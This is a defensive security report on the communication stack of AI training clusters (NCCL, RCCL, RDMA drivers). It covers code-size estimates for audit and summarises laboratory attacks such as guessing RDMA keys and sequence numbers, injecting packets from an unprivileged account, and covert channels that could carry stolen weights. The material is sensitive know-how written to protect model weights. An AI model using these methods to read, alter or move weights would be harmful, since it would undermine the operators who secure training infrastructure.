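The final write in step 4 notifies the receiving process, which a plain RDMA write does not do. The NIC treats the loop-back read in step 5 like a read from another machine, so the GPU buffer must permit remote reads. A kernel policy that refused to register any buffer for remote reads, to stop other machines from pulling data out, would break this flush, and NCCL would need another way to do it.

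A stolen key to the intermediate buffer exposes a few megabytes of data in transit (4 MiB per channel with the protocol for large messages) but not the program's own memory. Newer versions of NCCL have partly given up this separation for speed.

If a machine has no RDMA hardware, NCCL uses ordinary network sockets, which are much slower but still let the kernel apply its firewall rules and log traffic.

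### Why the library has so many variants

The messages in a training run range from a few bytes to gigabytes, and no single method is fast for all of them. NCCL has three protocols for passing data from one GPU to the next, which differ in how the receiving GPU detects that the data is complete.

| | Simple | LL (low latency) | LL128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of data | Chunks of up to 512 KiB | 4 bytes plus a 4-byte flag | 120 bytes plus an 8-byte flag |
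| Latency per hop | About 6 µs | About 1 µs | About 2 µs |
| Share of peak bandwidth | Nearly all | 25–50% | About 95% |
| Main limitation | Slow for small messages | No GPUDirect RDMA | Hardware must write 128 bytes as one unit |

The Simple protocol uses memory fences, instructions that make the GPU wait until earlier writes are visible. The fences take as long for small chunks as for large ones. LL sends a flag with every four bytes of data, so the receiver can use the data as soon as the flag arrives. But half of LL's traffic is flags, and between machines it has to keep its buffer in main memory so that the CPU can check the flags quickly. LL128 has far less overhead, but NCCL turns it off on systems that may split or reorder a 128-byte write, which would corrupt the data.

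*Demystifying NCCL* tested the protocols on 16 machines of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, with NVIDIA GH200 chips and network links of 25 GB/s. Between machines, LL and LL128 were fastest for all-reduces below 64 KiB, and Simple was much faster at gigabyte sizes. Inside a machine, LL128 came within about 5% of Simple's speed for large messages and nearly matched LL's for small ones.

The ring algorithm sends close to the minimum amount of data, but its number of steps grows with the number of GPUs. NCCL's tree algorithm sums the data up a binary tree and then broadcasts the result back down. With 1,024 machines of one GPU each, this takes about 20 hops, compared with 2,046 steps around a ring. A machine in the middle of a tree has more to send than one at the edge, so NCCL runs two trees at once and arranges them so that no machine is in the middle of both. On Alps, the tree performed better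 for small messages and the ring for large ones.

In another group of algorithms, switches add up the gradients. CollNet uses switches in the network, and NVLS uses the NVLink switches. Each GPU sends its data once and receives the sum once, so the 1 GB all-reduce would take about 20 ms over a 400 Gb/s link instead of 40. Operators who encrypt the traffic between GPUs don't get this speedup. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, CollNet is off by default.

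Three other parts of the library deal with the hardware:

- Transports move the data over a particular kind of link. Inside a machine, NCCL has one transport for direct GPU-to-GPU copies over NVLink or PCIe, another for shared main memory, and a third for NVLink switches. Between machines it has InfiniBand verbs (which also serves RoCE), sockets, and CollNet. On some machines with two processors, NCCL even sends data between two GPUs out through one NIC and back through another, because this avoids the slow link between the processors.
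- Channels split each operation into parallel parts. Each channel occupies one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), its general-purpose computing units, and can use a different NIC. Too many channels leave the 512 KiB slots half empty, so NCCL uses fewer for small messages.
- The topology search runs when a communicator, NCCL's term for a group of GPUs that exchange data, starts up. It maps the machine's GPUs, NICs and links and looks for good rings and trees. By default it also tries to keep a ring on the same NIC in every machine, because many clusters connect each machine's first NIC to one switch, its second NIC to another, and so on.

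A tuning model then estimates how long each combination of algorithm and protocol would take for a given message and picks the fastest. For NCCL 2.19, *Demystifying NCCL* lists ten combinations for all-reduce and 24 across the five main collective operations.

A single cluster needs only some of this code. The Alps results suggest that an operator with one type of GPU and a good RDMA network could handle large transfers with only the ring and the Simple protocol, though small messages would be somewhat slower. NVIDIA has to serve every customer's hardware from one library, so the number of variants is weak evidence that training itself needs a large library. Operators can set environment variables that force NCCL to use one algorithm and one protocol, but the unused code stays in the process.

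Several parts of NCCL can also be replaced at run time. NCCL looks for libraries with fixed names, such as libnccl-net.so for the network and libnccl-tuner.so for the tuning model, and loads whatever it finds. It can also read its settings from a file in the user's home directory. An attacker who can write to these places can run code inside the next training process. Someone with this access could often replace other libraries too, so the weakness isn't unique to NCCL. Setting the network plugin variable to "none" closes one such route without affecting clusters that use only the built-in network code.

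### How processes find each other, and who can join

The training job's launcher, not NCCL, starts the processes and gives each one a number, its rank. One process then asks NCCL for a unique ID, which the training program passes to the others without using NCCL. Each process uses the ID to contact the process that requested it and report its own network address. The processes then share the full list of addresses. According to AMD's *RCCL environment variables*, RCCL does this by passing the list around a ring, which takes N − 1 steps for N processes, or N/2 if the ring runs both ways.

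The first exchange is a bottleneck because every process contacts the same one. When more than 256 processes share an ID, NCCL spreads out their messages, aiming for 7,000 per second. At that rate, 100,000 processes would need about 14 seconds. Since version 2.23, a program can create several IDs to share the load, according to NVIDIA's release announcement. NCCL can also move this traffic from TCP to the fast network.

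By default, this step has no effective authentication. NCCL checks a 64-bit "magic" number when two processes connect over TCP. According to AMD's *Environment Variables*, which follows NVIDIA's text closely, the sockets used to set up InfiniBand connections have a default value, which anyone can read in the source code. Operators can change it, and AMD suggests using the job number to reduce accidental cross-talk between jobs. The start-up exchange has a separate number for each communicator. Both numbers guard against accidental connections, but NCCL doesn't encrypt its traffic by default, so an eavesdropper can copy a number and use it. NVIDIA's *Setup* makes users responsible for providing a secure network for both the start-up traffic and the data.

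NVIDIA now offers an optional fix. An operator can build NCCL with OpenSSL 3 and give every process in the job the same secret key of at least 32 bytes. NCCL then protects its own TCP connections with TLS 1.3 and returns an error if it can't. This keeps out machines that don't have the key and prevents an attacker on the network from altering the addresses and queue pair numbers that processes exchange over these connections.

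TLS doesn't cover InfiniBand, RoCE, NVLink, shared memory or plugins with their own transport, so the gradients still cross an RDMA network unencrypted. All processes share one key, so one compromised machine can pose as any other. The operator has to distribute the key and the unique IDs safely, because NCCL does not. Loading OpenSSL into the training process also enlarges the trusted code base. For a cluster whose operators worry mainly about intruders on the management network, TLS is probably still worth using.

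### What has changed since version 2.19.1

Most of the later changes are meant to take work off the GPU's SMs. *Zero-SM NCCL* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study by ETH Zurich and NVIDIA based on version 2.32.3, reports that NCCL needed 8 SMs to fill the NVLink connections of a Pascal GPU and needs 32 on Blackwell, more than a fifth of the 148 on a B200. Training computations also need these SMs. On a machine with eight B200s, an all-gather of 144 MiB with NCCL's older ring code slowed the matrix multiplications running next to it by a median of 33%. A newer method that needs only a few SMs reduced the slowdown to 6%, and a design that uses dedicated copy engines instead of SMs reduced it to 4%.

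The newer method depends on symmetric memory, which NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.27.3* introduced. All GPUs in a group register a buffer together and share the buffers' locations. A GPU can then write directly into another's buffer, without the intermediate copy or a clear-to-send message each time. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.28.3* added functions that let a program's own GPU code communicate, including over the network. That code issues the network operations itself, whereas previously NCCL's code on the host controlled when each transfer started. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.29.2* added one-sided operations, in which one GPU writes to another without a matching receive call.

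Direct access to program buffers matters most for the secrecy and integrity of the weights. He et al. changed the training framework Megatron-LM so that the memory pool for FSDP's parameters and gradients became one symmetric window. If such a window is open to the network, an attacker with a stolen address and remote key can overwrite the weights in place, and can read them if the registration also permits remote reads. With the older staged design, the same theft gives access only to the intermediate buffers. An operator who values this protection more than a few percent of speed can turn off symmetric memory with the environment variable NCCL_WIN_ENABLE and still use the staged path.

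The library also keeps getting new features. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* lists another transport, a separate choice of algorithm for each operation, a new cost model, and support for several proxy threads for GPU-initiated networking. The release also fixed a bug that corrupted data when several symmetric windows shared the same underlying memory. The bug was accidental, but it could have made a training run sum wrong numbers, which is the kind of integrity failure a saboteur would aim for. The old ring and tree code remains, and He and colleagues used it as their "legacy" baseline. An auditor who reviewed version 2.19.1 would still recognise the main path but would have to review a lot of new code beside it.

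### RCCL and what it took from MSCCL++

AMD built RCCL from NCCL's source code. In Debian's RCCL package, the header of *utils.cpp* has NVIDIA's copyright notice, followed by AMD's notice for modifications. RCCL uses NCCL's setting names, and its version numbers follow NCCL's. AMD's *Changelog for RCCL* lists compatibility with NCCL 2.21.5 as a change in RCCL 2.21.5. Like NCCL, RCCL uses ring and tree algorithms. According to AMD's *RCCL Documentation*, it sends data within a machine over PCIe and xGMI, AMD's counterpart to NVLink.

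The copies aren't identical, and hardware-dependent features can arrive later. For example, AMD's *ROCm consolidated changelog* doesn't list the LL128 protocol for one family of AMD chips until RCCL 2.22.3. AMD has also added code that NCCL doesn't have. The RCCL release that matched NCCL 2.21.5 added MSCCL++, a communication library from Microsoft, for what the changelog calls "specific contexts". According to AMD's *RCCL usage tips*, RCCL can use MSCCL++'s GPU code for all-reduce and all-gather at certain message sizes if the operator sets an environment variable. An older addition, MSCCL, runs custom algorithms that the user supplies as XML files, and is on by default on AMD's MI300X.

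MSCCL++ adds code to RCCL without replacing any, because RCCL still uses its own algorithms for the operations and message sizes that MSCCL++ does not handle. A flaw in code that AMD took from NCCL probably exists in both libraries until each company fixes it. Switching from NVIDIA to AMD GPUs therefore protects less against software flaws than switching to an independent design would.

### How much of a training step is communication

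How much protecting the communication stack slows training depends on how much of each training step the stack takes up. Li and colleagues obtained measurements from a company's production clusters for five models, running on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, that the company did not let them name. The maximum share of a training step spent on communication was 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% for the five models, which are not necessarily language models.

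Communication slows training most when it is exposed, meaning that a GPU waits for data and has nothing else to compute. *DMuon-2* (2026), a paper on training with optimisers that work on whole matrices, measured exposed communication for the model Wall-OSS-0.5. In one baseline on 128 GPUs, sending updated parameters between machines took half of each step, with no computation running at the same time. The paper's design overlaps this transfer with the previous step. An overlapped transfer still slows computation because it uses SMs, but the effect is much smaller. In He and colleagues' tests with language models of 15 to 405 billion parameters on 32 or 64 GPUs, the overlapped computation ran 3–4% slower.

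If exposed communication takes a fraction f of a training step, and a protection makes that communication take s times as long, the whole step takes 1 + f(s − 1) times as long. Making communication 10% slower would lengthen the step by 2% if f is 0.2, and by 5.5% if f is 0.55. A protection that halved the bandwidth would lengthen the step by 55% if f is 0.55. Overlapping communication with computation reduces f, so Li and colleagues' percentages are best read as upper limits for f, at least for jobs like theirs.

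Links carry very different amounts of traffic, which matters when choosing which ones to protect. For GPT-style models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the bytes. This traffic usually stays on NVLink. If it does, encrypting only the network between machines would affect under 1% of the bytes, though these travel over much slower links and include the summed gradients. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, add an all-to-all exchange around each expert layer, and this may cross machines.

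Training traffic for ordinary GPT models is regular enough that Li and colleagues could calculate the number and size of the messages between every pair of GPUs from the model's architecture and the way engineers had split it. An eavesdropper can try to work backwards from the messages to the architecture. Encryption would conceal the weights and gradients, but the sizes and timing of the messages could still reveal the number of layers or the width of the model, unless the operator pads or reshapes the traffic.

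## Code counts: how large the communication stack is

Meeting RAND's condition for SL4, that people can review the remaining code comprehensively, depends first on how much code there is. Nobody seems to have published a count for the whole communication stack, but most of its layers have been counted, at different times and with different methods.

### Counts by layer

Debian, a Linux distribution, lists a line count for every package it ships. Debian's *Index of /data/main/r/rdma-core* shows that these counts come from sloccount, which skips blank lines and comments. *Source Code Overview*, an automated analysis of Amazon's NCCL network plugin, counted only hand-maintained production code and listed 2,283 lines of tests separately.

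The Linux kernel's RDMA code is in drivers/infiniband, which also supports RoCE despite its name. *Unit Size*, an automated analysis of that directory, counts 230,790 lines inside functions. That is 71.3% of the code, so the whole directory has about 324,000 lines.

| Layer | Version and date | Lines of code | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL | 2.22.3, July 2024 | 37,122 (C and C++) | Debian, sloccount |
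| RCCL | 5.4.3, 2023 | 40,074 (C and C++) | Debian, sloccount |
| Amazon's network plugin | May 2025 | 16,941 | *Source Code Overview*, without tests |
| libfabric, which Amazon's plugin needs | 2.1.0, 2025 | 387,262 (C) | Debian, sloccount |
| rdma-core, the user-space RDMA library | 56.1, 2025 | 171,361 (C) | Debian, sloccount |
| Linux drivers/infiniband | 2026 | About 324,000 | *Unit Size*, scaled up from lines in functions |
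| NVIDIA's open GPU kernel driver | 550.163.01, 2025 | 1,166,216 (C and C++) | Debian, sloccount |
| The whole Linux kernel | 6.19.6, 2026 | 27,010,185 (C) | Debian, sloccount |

In 2019, Mellanox put drivers/infiniband at about 400,000 lines in some 540 files. That is more than the 2026 count, but the directory probably hasn't shrunk. Mellanox may have included comments and blank lines. In a copy of the kernel hosted by OpenBMC, a firmware project, 17,659,842 of the 22,986,852 lines in the drivers directory (77%) are code. If Mellanox counted every line, the same ratio would give about 307,000 lines of code in 2019, slightly fewer than in 2026.

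The NCCL and RCCL counts aren't quite comparable either. RCCL's count probably includes tests, because Debian builds a test package from RCCL's source. NCCL's tests are in a separate repository, according to NVIDIA's *NCCL*.

NCCL, rdma-core, drivers/infiniband and the GPU kernel driver total about 1.7 million lines of code. NCCL is about 2% of that, so removing it without a replacement would still leave almost all of the code to review. The GPU kernel driver is more than two thirds of the total. This count includes it because GPUDirect RDMA depends on it, although a training run needs it even on a single GPU with no network.

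Amazon's plugin has under 17,000 lines of code, but it needs libfabric, which is 23 times its size. Libfabric is a library that gives programs one interface to many kinds of network.

### Code that outsiders cannot count

The largest gap in these counts is firmware. NVIDIA's open GPU driver relies on closed firmware that runs on a processor inside the GPU. Debian lists the package containing it at 37,155,432 bytes, but that size can't be converted into a line count because the package is compressed and may include firmware for several GPU generations. NVIDIA's user-space CUDA driver, which every training process loads, is also closed.

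NIC makers don't publish their firmware's source code either, although the kernel contains a hint of its size. The header file mlx5_ifc.h, which describes the format of the messages that NVIDIA's mlx5 network driver exchanges with the card, had 9,607 lines of code in 2025. Most switch firmware is closed, as is NVIDIA's commercial software for managing InfiniBand subnets. An auditor could read OpenSM, an open-source subnet manager, and count its lines.

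The mlx5 driver itself is open source, but nobody seems to have published a line count for it. The 324,000 lines include mlx5_ib, the part in drivers/infiniband, but not mlx5_core, which is among the kernel's Ethernet drivers.

### What one fixed cluster needs

Most of this code supports hardware and uses that any single cluster lacks. Suppose a cluster has one model of NVIDIA GPU, one model of NVIDIA NIC and a fixed topology. Its operator could do without:

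- Other vendors' network drivers. *RDMA Core Userspace Libraries and Daemons*, the project's own description, lists 18 kernel drivers that rdma-core supports, and this cluster uses one.
- Storage and other protocols that run over RDMA, such as SCSI over RDMA and IP over InfiniBand, along with rdma-core's three background services. This assumes that the cluster's storage uses another network, which is often not the case.
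- NCCL's transports for ordinary sockets and for summing in switches. NCCL would still need TCP for the start-up exchange.
- The tree algorithms and the LL and LL128 protocols, at some cost in speed for small messages.
- The topology search, the tuning model and the plugin loaders, because the operator can work out the rings once and write them into the code.

The lengths of the kernel's functions give a rough idea of how much the first item saves. According to *Unit Size*, functions of more than 100 lines contain 16% of the function code in drivers/infiniband. The share is 18% in the device drivers but only 5–6% in the shared core and the protocols. These figures imply that the device drivers make up about four fifths of the directory, or some 260,000 lines, an average of about 14,000 for each of the 18 drivers. The mlx5 part is probably larger than average because the driver supports so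 many features.

The next table estimates what would be left. The ranges are rough judgements, not counts from an existing stack, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Part | Published count | Estimate for one cluster | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL | 37,000 | 12,000–20,000 | A third to a half of the library remains |
| rdma-core | 171,000 | 30,000–60,000 | The verbs library and the mlx5 code remain |
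| drivers/infiniband | 324,000 | 60,000–90,000 | The shared core and mlx5_ib remain |
| mlx5_core | None | 40,000–120,000 | Lower for InfiniBand, higher for RoCE, which also needs the Ethernet code |
| Total | 532,000 plus mlx5_core | About 140,000–290,000 | |

At 200 lines an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, one person could read the remainder in 700 to 1,450 hours, less than a working year. RAND's condition therefore looks achievable for this part of the stack, if the operator can repeat the work after updates. The GPU kernel driver would take about 5,800 hours at the same rate, and it is harder to shrink. An operator can leave out the modules that drive displays, but the main module supports many GPU models. Separating out the code for one model would mean maintaining a private version of NVIDIA's code.

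LegoOS, a research operating system, has a reduced RDMA stack. According to *Infiniband Subsystem*, a page of its documentation, the developers ported only three modules from Linux: the shared core and the two halves of the driver for an older Mellanox NIC. They had tested the result on a single NIC model. LegoOS doesn't support the kernel interface that lets ordinary programs use verbs, so NCCL could not run on it unless the interface were added back.

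An operator can't reach these numbers through build settings alone. NVIDIA says NCCL compiles its GPU code for every supported GPU architecture by default, and that the operator can restrict it to one. This makes the binary smaller but leaves most of the source that a reviewer has to read. Linux allows larger reductions because administrators can build a kernel without the drivers they don't need. In OpenBMC's copy of Linux, drivers take up 17.7 million lines, while the directory with the scheduler and other central functions has 305,093.

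Cutting NCCL down means deleting source code and then maintaining a private version. The operator would lose some of the benefit of NVIDIA's testing and have to port each security fix by hand. Assuming a fixed topology is also a simplification, because machines fail during long training runs. The operator would need either spares that can take a failed machine's place in the ring or code that can rearrange the ring.

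Trimming the files around the library is much easier. In December 2024, Google Cloud split its container image for NCCL in two. The diagnostic image is about 10 GB and includes debugging tools and benchmarks. The production image is about 230 MB, 98% smaller, and includes only the files an installer needs. The production image leaves out tools an intruder might use, but NCCL itself stays the same size.

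### How fast the code grows

The NCCL count in the first table is already out of date. Debian's *nvidia-nccl* lists version 2.29.7 in the distribution's development branch, and NVIDIA has released later versions. According to Debian's *Source Package* pages, the compressed source package grew 25% in eight months, from 354.1 kB for version 2.18.5 in November 2023 to 442.1 kB for version 2.22.3 in July 2024. If the code had kept growing at that pace, NCCL would have passed 70,000 lines by July 2026. This projection rests on only two data points, but NVIDIA's list of features also suggests that the code has kept growing.

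NVIDIA's documentation now describes functions that shrink, grow or revoke a communicator. They help a run survive the loss of a GPU, so they might be useful on a fixed cluster. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.29.7* mentions Python bindings and a compatibility layer for GPU programs compiled with earlier 2.29 releases. The layer is useful only to customers who don't recompile everything together.

Cloud providers add their own code. Google's package for NCCL had a network plugin and a tuning plugin by the end of 2024. Google added an experimental profiler in March 2025, loaded it by default from June and announced always-on telemetry in July. In May 2026 it added a plugin that sets NCCL's environment variables; NCCL 2.28.7 and later load this plugin automatically. All of these plugins enlarge the trusted code base. The network plugin is hard to give up on Google's machines, but exchanging gradients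 does not require the profiler or the telemetry, which help operators find slow machines.

The layers underneath are growing more slowly. By Debian's count, NVIDIA's GPU kernel driver grew 11% in about a year, from 1,055,621 lines of C and C++ in the 535 branch to 1,172,383 in the 555 branch. The C code in Debian's Linux packages grew 15% between version 6.1, from late 2022, and version 6.19, from early 2026. But the GPU driver's growth of about 117,000 lines is three times the size of NCCL 2.22.3, so an operator who trims NCCL but accepts every driver update will probably end up with more code to trust.

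### What line counts show about risk

As a measure of danger, a line count has several weaknesses.

A line count doesn't show which code an attacker can reach. In its 2019 talk, Mellanox put the headers that define the RDMA interface between programs and the kernel at about 7,000 lines, with 397 data structures, and warned that parts of the interface were defined elsewhere. An unprivileged local attacker starts from this interface, so the code that reads input from it deserves far more attention per line than code that only starts up the card. The 9,607 lines of mlx5_ifc.h describe data and contain almost no executable code. Drivers for absent hardware normally never load, so deleting them saves review time but removes little code that an attacker could have used.

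Line counts also don't reflect the privileges code runs with. A trimmed NCCL of about 20,000 lines would still have direct access to the weights, so a reviewer who can't cover everything should probably start with that code and the kernel code behind the RDMA interface.

Code quality also varies. *Unit Size* lists 229 functions of more than 100 lines in drivers/infiniband. The longest has 582 lines. Another has 491 lines and a McCabe index of 168, which means that 168 independent paths run through it, more than a reviewer can easily keep in mind. The long functions are concentrated in the device drivers, and a cluster with fixed hardware still needs one of those drivers. A high McCabe index doesn't always mean that a function is hard to check, because one that only translates error codes into names also scores highly.

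A line count can also fall because trust has moved to code that nobody outside the vendor can read. Mellanox described an experiment in which drivers offered their own interfaces to programs and the shared kernel code was reduced to a toolbox. It listed the results as much less code in the kernel and more trust in the driver and the device. NVIDIA's GPU driver similarly leaves work to closed firmware on the GPU. Comparing two stacks only by their lines of open-source code would favour the one with more of its logic in firmware, even though reviewers could check less of it.

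## Laboratory attacks on RDMA networks

Some of the risk in an RDMA network comes from the packet format and closed firmware, so counting lines of code would not reveal it. Researchers have studied this risk by attacking real network cards in the lab. They mostly attacked databases, storage and test programs, and none of the experiments below involved a model's weights. But the checks they tried to bypass also protect GPU buffers in a training cluster, so the results indicate how well those checks resist a deliberate attacker.

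### Predictable keys and unauthenticated packets

Rothenberger and colleagues made the broadest study, on network cards from Mellanox and Broadcom. In a workshop summary of the study, co-author Taranov (2021) listed ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks, four adversary models and eight mitigations.

The adversary models differ in what the attacker controls at the start. As Xing and colleagues describe them, they are:

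- an ordinary client on another machine, who can open RDMA connections to the victim's service but can't forge packets
- someone with administrator rights on another machine, who can forge them
- someone who controls the network itself
- someone who has already planted malware in a program that uses RDMA, and wants to move data out quietly.

Taranov and Rothenberger list the ten weaknesses beside their published code. Six of them let an attacker guess numbers needed for an attack. Remote keys have little randomness, the generator that produces them starts from a fixed value, and all protection domains share that generator. Queue pair numbers count upward, successive memory regions get neighbouring addresses, and many programs start their packet sequence numbers at a constant. The other four are the lack of encryption and authentication, poor means of detecting attacks, programs that keep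 all their queue pairs in a single protection domain, and a form of on-demand paging that can open a process's entire address space to the NIC.

An attacker who can't see the traffic would have to guess 80 bits if the queue pair number, remote key and sequence number were all random. But queue pair numbers are sequential, which makes their 24 bits predictable, and most of the remote key's 32 bits are predictable too. Xing and colleagues report that Broadcom's cards generated each key by adding 256 to the previous one. That leaves mainly the 24-bit sequence number, which has 16.8 million possible values. The attackers could try all of them in 10 seconds on a Mellanox card and 23 seconds on a Broadcom card. A wrong sequence number doesn't disturb the victim's connection, so an attacker can keep guessing. A wrong memory address in an otherwise valid packet can break the connection, so an attacker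 gets far fewer tries at that.

RDMA's access checks are safe only if outsiders can't read or guess these numbers, and on the cards tested they could do both. Better random numbers would stop only attackers who can't see the traffic. Authenticating each packet with a secret key would also stop those who can, and predictable remote keys would then help only an attacker who already has a valid connection.

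The risk to model weights depends on whether an attack lets someone read memory or only change it. An attacker with administrator rights on one machine can inject packets into a connection between two others. A forged write changes the victim's memory, but a forged read gains the attacker little because the victim's NIC sends the response to the other end of the real connection.

Another of the six attacks does let the attacker read data. The attacker has a legitimate connection to the victim and uses a remote key that the victim gave to someone else, and the NIC returns the data on the attacker's connection. Separate protection domains would block this, but the study found that many open-source RDMA systems use only one. Of the other four attacks, one breaks connections with malformed packets, two exhaust the NIC's resources, and one uses RDMA to help malware that is already running.

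### Injection from an ordinary account

*NeVerMore*, by the ETH Zurich group behind the 2021 injection tool and one more author, showed that an ordinary user could inject packets into any RDMA connection on the same NIC, even one that belonged to a kernel module. The attack worked over both InfiniBand and RoCE. The 2021 tool had needed administrator rights because it sent raw network packets, and people had considered it impossible to forge packets on native InfiniBand, where NICs offer no raw access. The researchers tested 31 cards of five models: Mellanox's ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx, and two from Broadcom.

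The attack relies on two design choices: an RDMA packet contains the receiver's queue pair number but not the sender's, and none of the tested NICs stops two processes from creating queue pairs that point to the same remote one. The receiving NIC therefore can't tell the two processes' packets apart. The attacker never touches the victim's queue pair, so the kernel's record of which process owns which queue pair stays intact. The kernel documentation describes verbs as safe for unprivileged processes, which is too generous for these cards.

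The attacker needs an account on the machine at one end of the connection and access to the same NIC. The attack works only if the machine does not use NIC virtualisation to give each user a separate virtual card. The attacker must also find the sequence number, which took at most 1.6 seconds on a 25 Gb/s ConnectX-6 Dx, eight times faster than with the earlier tool.

The demonstration used NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a machine use solid-state drives in another machine as if they were its own. The attack ran from an account without administrator rights and overwrote blocks on a remote drive, bypassing the file system's permissions. It worked against both the Linux kernel's implementation and SPDK, a widely used storage library that runs in user space.

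In another attack, forged RDMA writes made a storage client accept false data in place of what was on the drive. The attack worked against SPDK, which registers its memory once, under a single key, and leaves it open to remote access. The kernel's client opens each buffer only during a transfer, and the researchers judged it mostly resilient. Like SPDK, NCCL leaves its buffers registered between transfers.

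Encrypting the network did not stop the local attacker. *NeVerMore* tested IPsec between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards. IPsec policies depend on the machines' addresses and not on the user, so the forged packets went out with valid protection. The older injection tool failed because IPsec dropped its packets. The paper notes that IPsec isn't available for InfiniBand because it isn't based on IP.

An administrator on another machine can also use the new tool, after giving that machine's NIC the address of the machine to impersonate. On RoCE, this is an ordinary network setting. On their own InfiniBand cluster, the researchers could always change a port's address, although people generally believed that only the subnet manager could assign addresses. The subnet manager restored the correct address, but sometimes only after several seconds, which was long enough to inject packets.

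Two other attacks only interrupt service. An administrator on a RoCE network forged the notifications that NICs use to report congestion and cut a victim's bandwidth from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s. Any user on the network could also send a false disconnect request to a program on another machine, even with IPsec on, if the program's connection had been set up through Linux's RDMA connection manager. The researchers read the keys needed for this attack off the network, and they also built a tool that finds such keys in about an hour on a machine where the attacker has an account. NCCL exchanges its queue pair numbers over its own TCP connections, so the false disconnect should not affect it, but a training job's storage could still be vulnerable.

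Taranov (2022), in *Exploiting RDMA Mistakes in NVMe-oF Storage Applications*, proposed adding the sender's queue pair number to every packet. This would add four bytes, or 0.1% of a 4,096-byte packet, but would require changing the InfiniBand standard and every NIC that follows it. Alternatively, a firmware update could make NICs refuse a second queue pair with the same destination. This is simpler but could slow down connection set-up, and a local attacker could use the refusals to discover whom other users are connected to.

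Programs can also authenticate their own data if they close the buffer to remote access before checking it, as the 2007 standard advises. NCCL would have to do the same, or copy the data to a private buffer and check the copy.

### Leaks and faults in shared hardware

A NIC keeps the records it needs most often, such as address translation tables, in a small on-board memory. If a request needs a record that isn't there, the NIC fetches it from main memory over the PCIe bus, which takes measurably longer. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) pointed out this timing difference without building an attack on it.

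*Pythia* (Tsai, Payer and Zhang, 2019) demonstrates a timing attack on RDMA network cards. The attacker is an ordinary client of a server that shares its memory over RDMA. It runs on a different machine from the victim and controls neither the victim nor the server. By timing its own reads, it learns whether the victim has recently accessed a particular part of the server's memory. On a ConnectX-4, each attempt took 57 µs and was right 97% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The leak is fairly coarse, since the card appears to load the records of eight 4 KB pages at once, which would limit the resolution to about 32 KB.

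The attack also worked on ConnectX-5 cards and in CloudLab, a shared research cloud, while 129 of the cluster's 199 machines were in use. Its accuracy varied more in CloudLab. The server's software can't observe the attack. *Pythia* reveals which data a victim uses but not the data itself, so it can't steal weights. A data-parallel job tends to access the same buffers in the same order at every step, so the pattern reveals little.

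Covert channels are a bigger concern for a defender who limits outgoing data, because they let an intruder who already has the weights pass them to an accomplice. *Bankrupt Covert Channel* (2020) used RDMA reads to signal between two machines through a third. The sender slows one bank of the third machine's memory, and the receiver times its own reads from that bank. Two groups of machines are therefore not fully separated if both can read from the same storage server over RDMA.

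*NVBleed* (2025) did something similar over NVLink, with a covert channel between two GPUs that carried more than 70 kbit/s with an error rate of 4.78%. At 70 kbit/s, sending a 100-billion-parameter model (200 GB) would take about 265 days, before any error correction. *NVBleed* also identified which of 18 scientific and deep learning programs was running, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of up to 97.78%. Some leakage crossed between virtual machines on Google Cloud and was enough to recognise characters in a 3D graphics program.

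Rowhammer attacks rapidly access some rows of a memory chip to flip bits in the rows next to them. Researchers have flipped bits in a server's main memory using only packets sent over RDMA, and used the flipped bits to run code on the server. *GPUBreach* (2026) is about using Rowhammer on GPUs to gain higher privileges. Nobody seems to have flipped bits in GPU memory over a network.

### NVIDIA's claims beside the findings

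The laboratory results contradict some of the claims in NVIDIA's article on InfiniBand security and are compatible with others.

| NVIDIA's claim | Laboratory finding | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Root access can't override the keys | No experiment switched off a key check; attackers passed it with the right values | No, but the claim leaves out the easier route |
| Hardware instantly drops packets with an invalid sequence number | It does, but *NeVerMore* tried every number in 1.6 seconds | No |
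| Hardware handles the connection handshake, and the subnet manager manages it | An ordinary program set up a working queue pair without any handshake | Yes |
| Remote keys prevent unauthorised reads and writes, even during an active attack | With a predictable key, forged writes changed a storage client's memory | Yes |
| A hard-coded identity makes spoofing nearly impossible | An administrator changed a port's network address and impersonated another machine | Partly: the identity stayed the same, but connections use the address |

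NVIDIA considers an attacker who controls one server and tries to bypass the network's rules. In these experiments, no such attacker got past the partition key into another InfiniBand partition, though none seems to have tried very hard. A management key unknown to the attacker might also have prevented the address change, and NVIDIA recommends a firewall for management traffic on servers that customers control directly. *NeVerMore* doesn't mention either protection, so an operator would have to repeat the test with both turned on to see whether they stop the attack.

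NVIDIA and *NeVerMore* disagree mainly about an attacker on the victim's own machine. NVIDIA argues that putting the transport in hardware leaves no room for "kernel bypass hacks". But the local attack in *NeVerMore* succeeds because the hardware accepts work directly from any process and doesn't identify that process to the receiver. The keys identify only the connection, so they can't distinguish between two processes that both claim to be its sender. Moving the checks from software into hardware weakened protection against this attacker, because the kernel would have kept the two processes apart on an ordinary TCP connection.

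### What a single-tenant cluster changes

*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes RDMA's key model as suitable for trusted high-performance clusters but risky in public clouds. A company that trains on its own cluster can disregard most of these attacks only if no machine in the cluster is compromised, which a defender at SL5 can't assume.

| Attacker | In a single-tenant cluster | What the experiments imply |
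|---|---|---|
| Another customer's client | Gone | No strangers guessing keys or timing reads |
| An ordinary process on a training machine | Remains, if it can open the RDMA device | Forged writes into the job's connections, even with IPsec |
| An administrator on a machine outside the job | Remains | Forged writes, unless the network authenticates packets or keeps the machine out of the partition |
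| A compromised machine inside the job | Remains | Reads and writes with valid or guessed keys, even with encryption |
| Someone in a switch or on a cable | Remains | Reading and changing all unprotected traffic |

The local process is the easiest to deal with. The injection tool needs the NIC's device file, so an operator can give only the training job permission to open it. Monitoring agents and similar services rarely need RDMA, but a storage client may well need it and could use the same NIC as the training job. A separate NIC for storage would remove the overlap but require more hardware.

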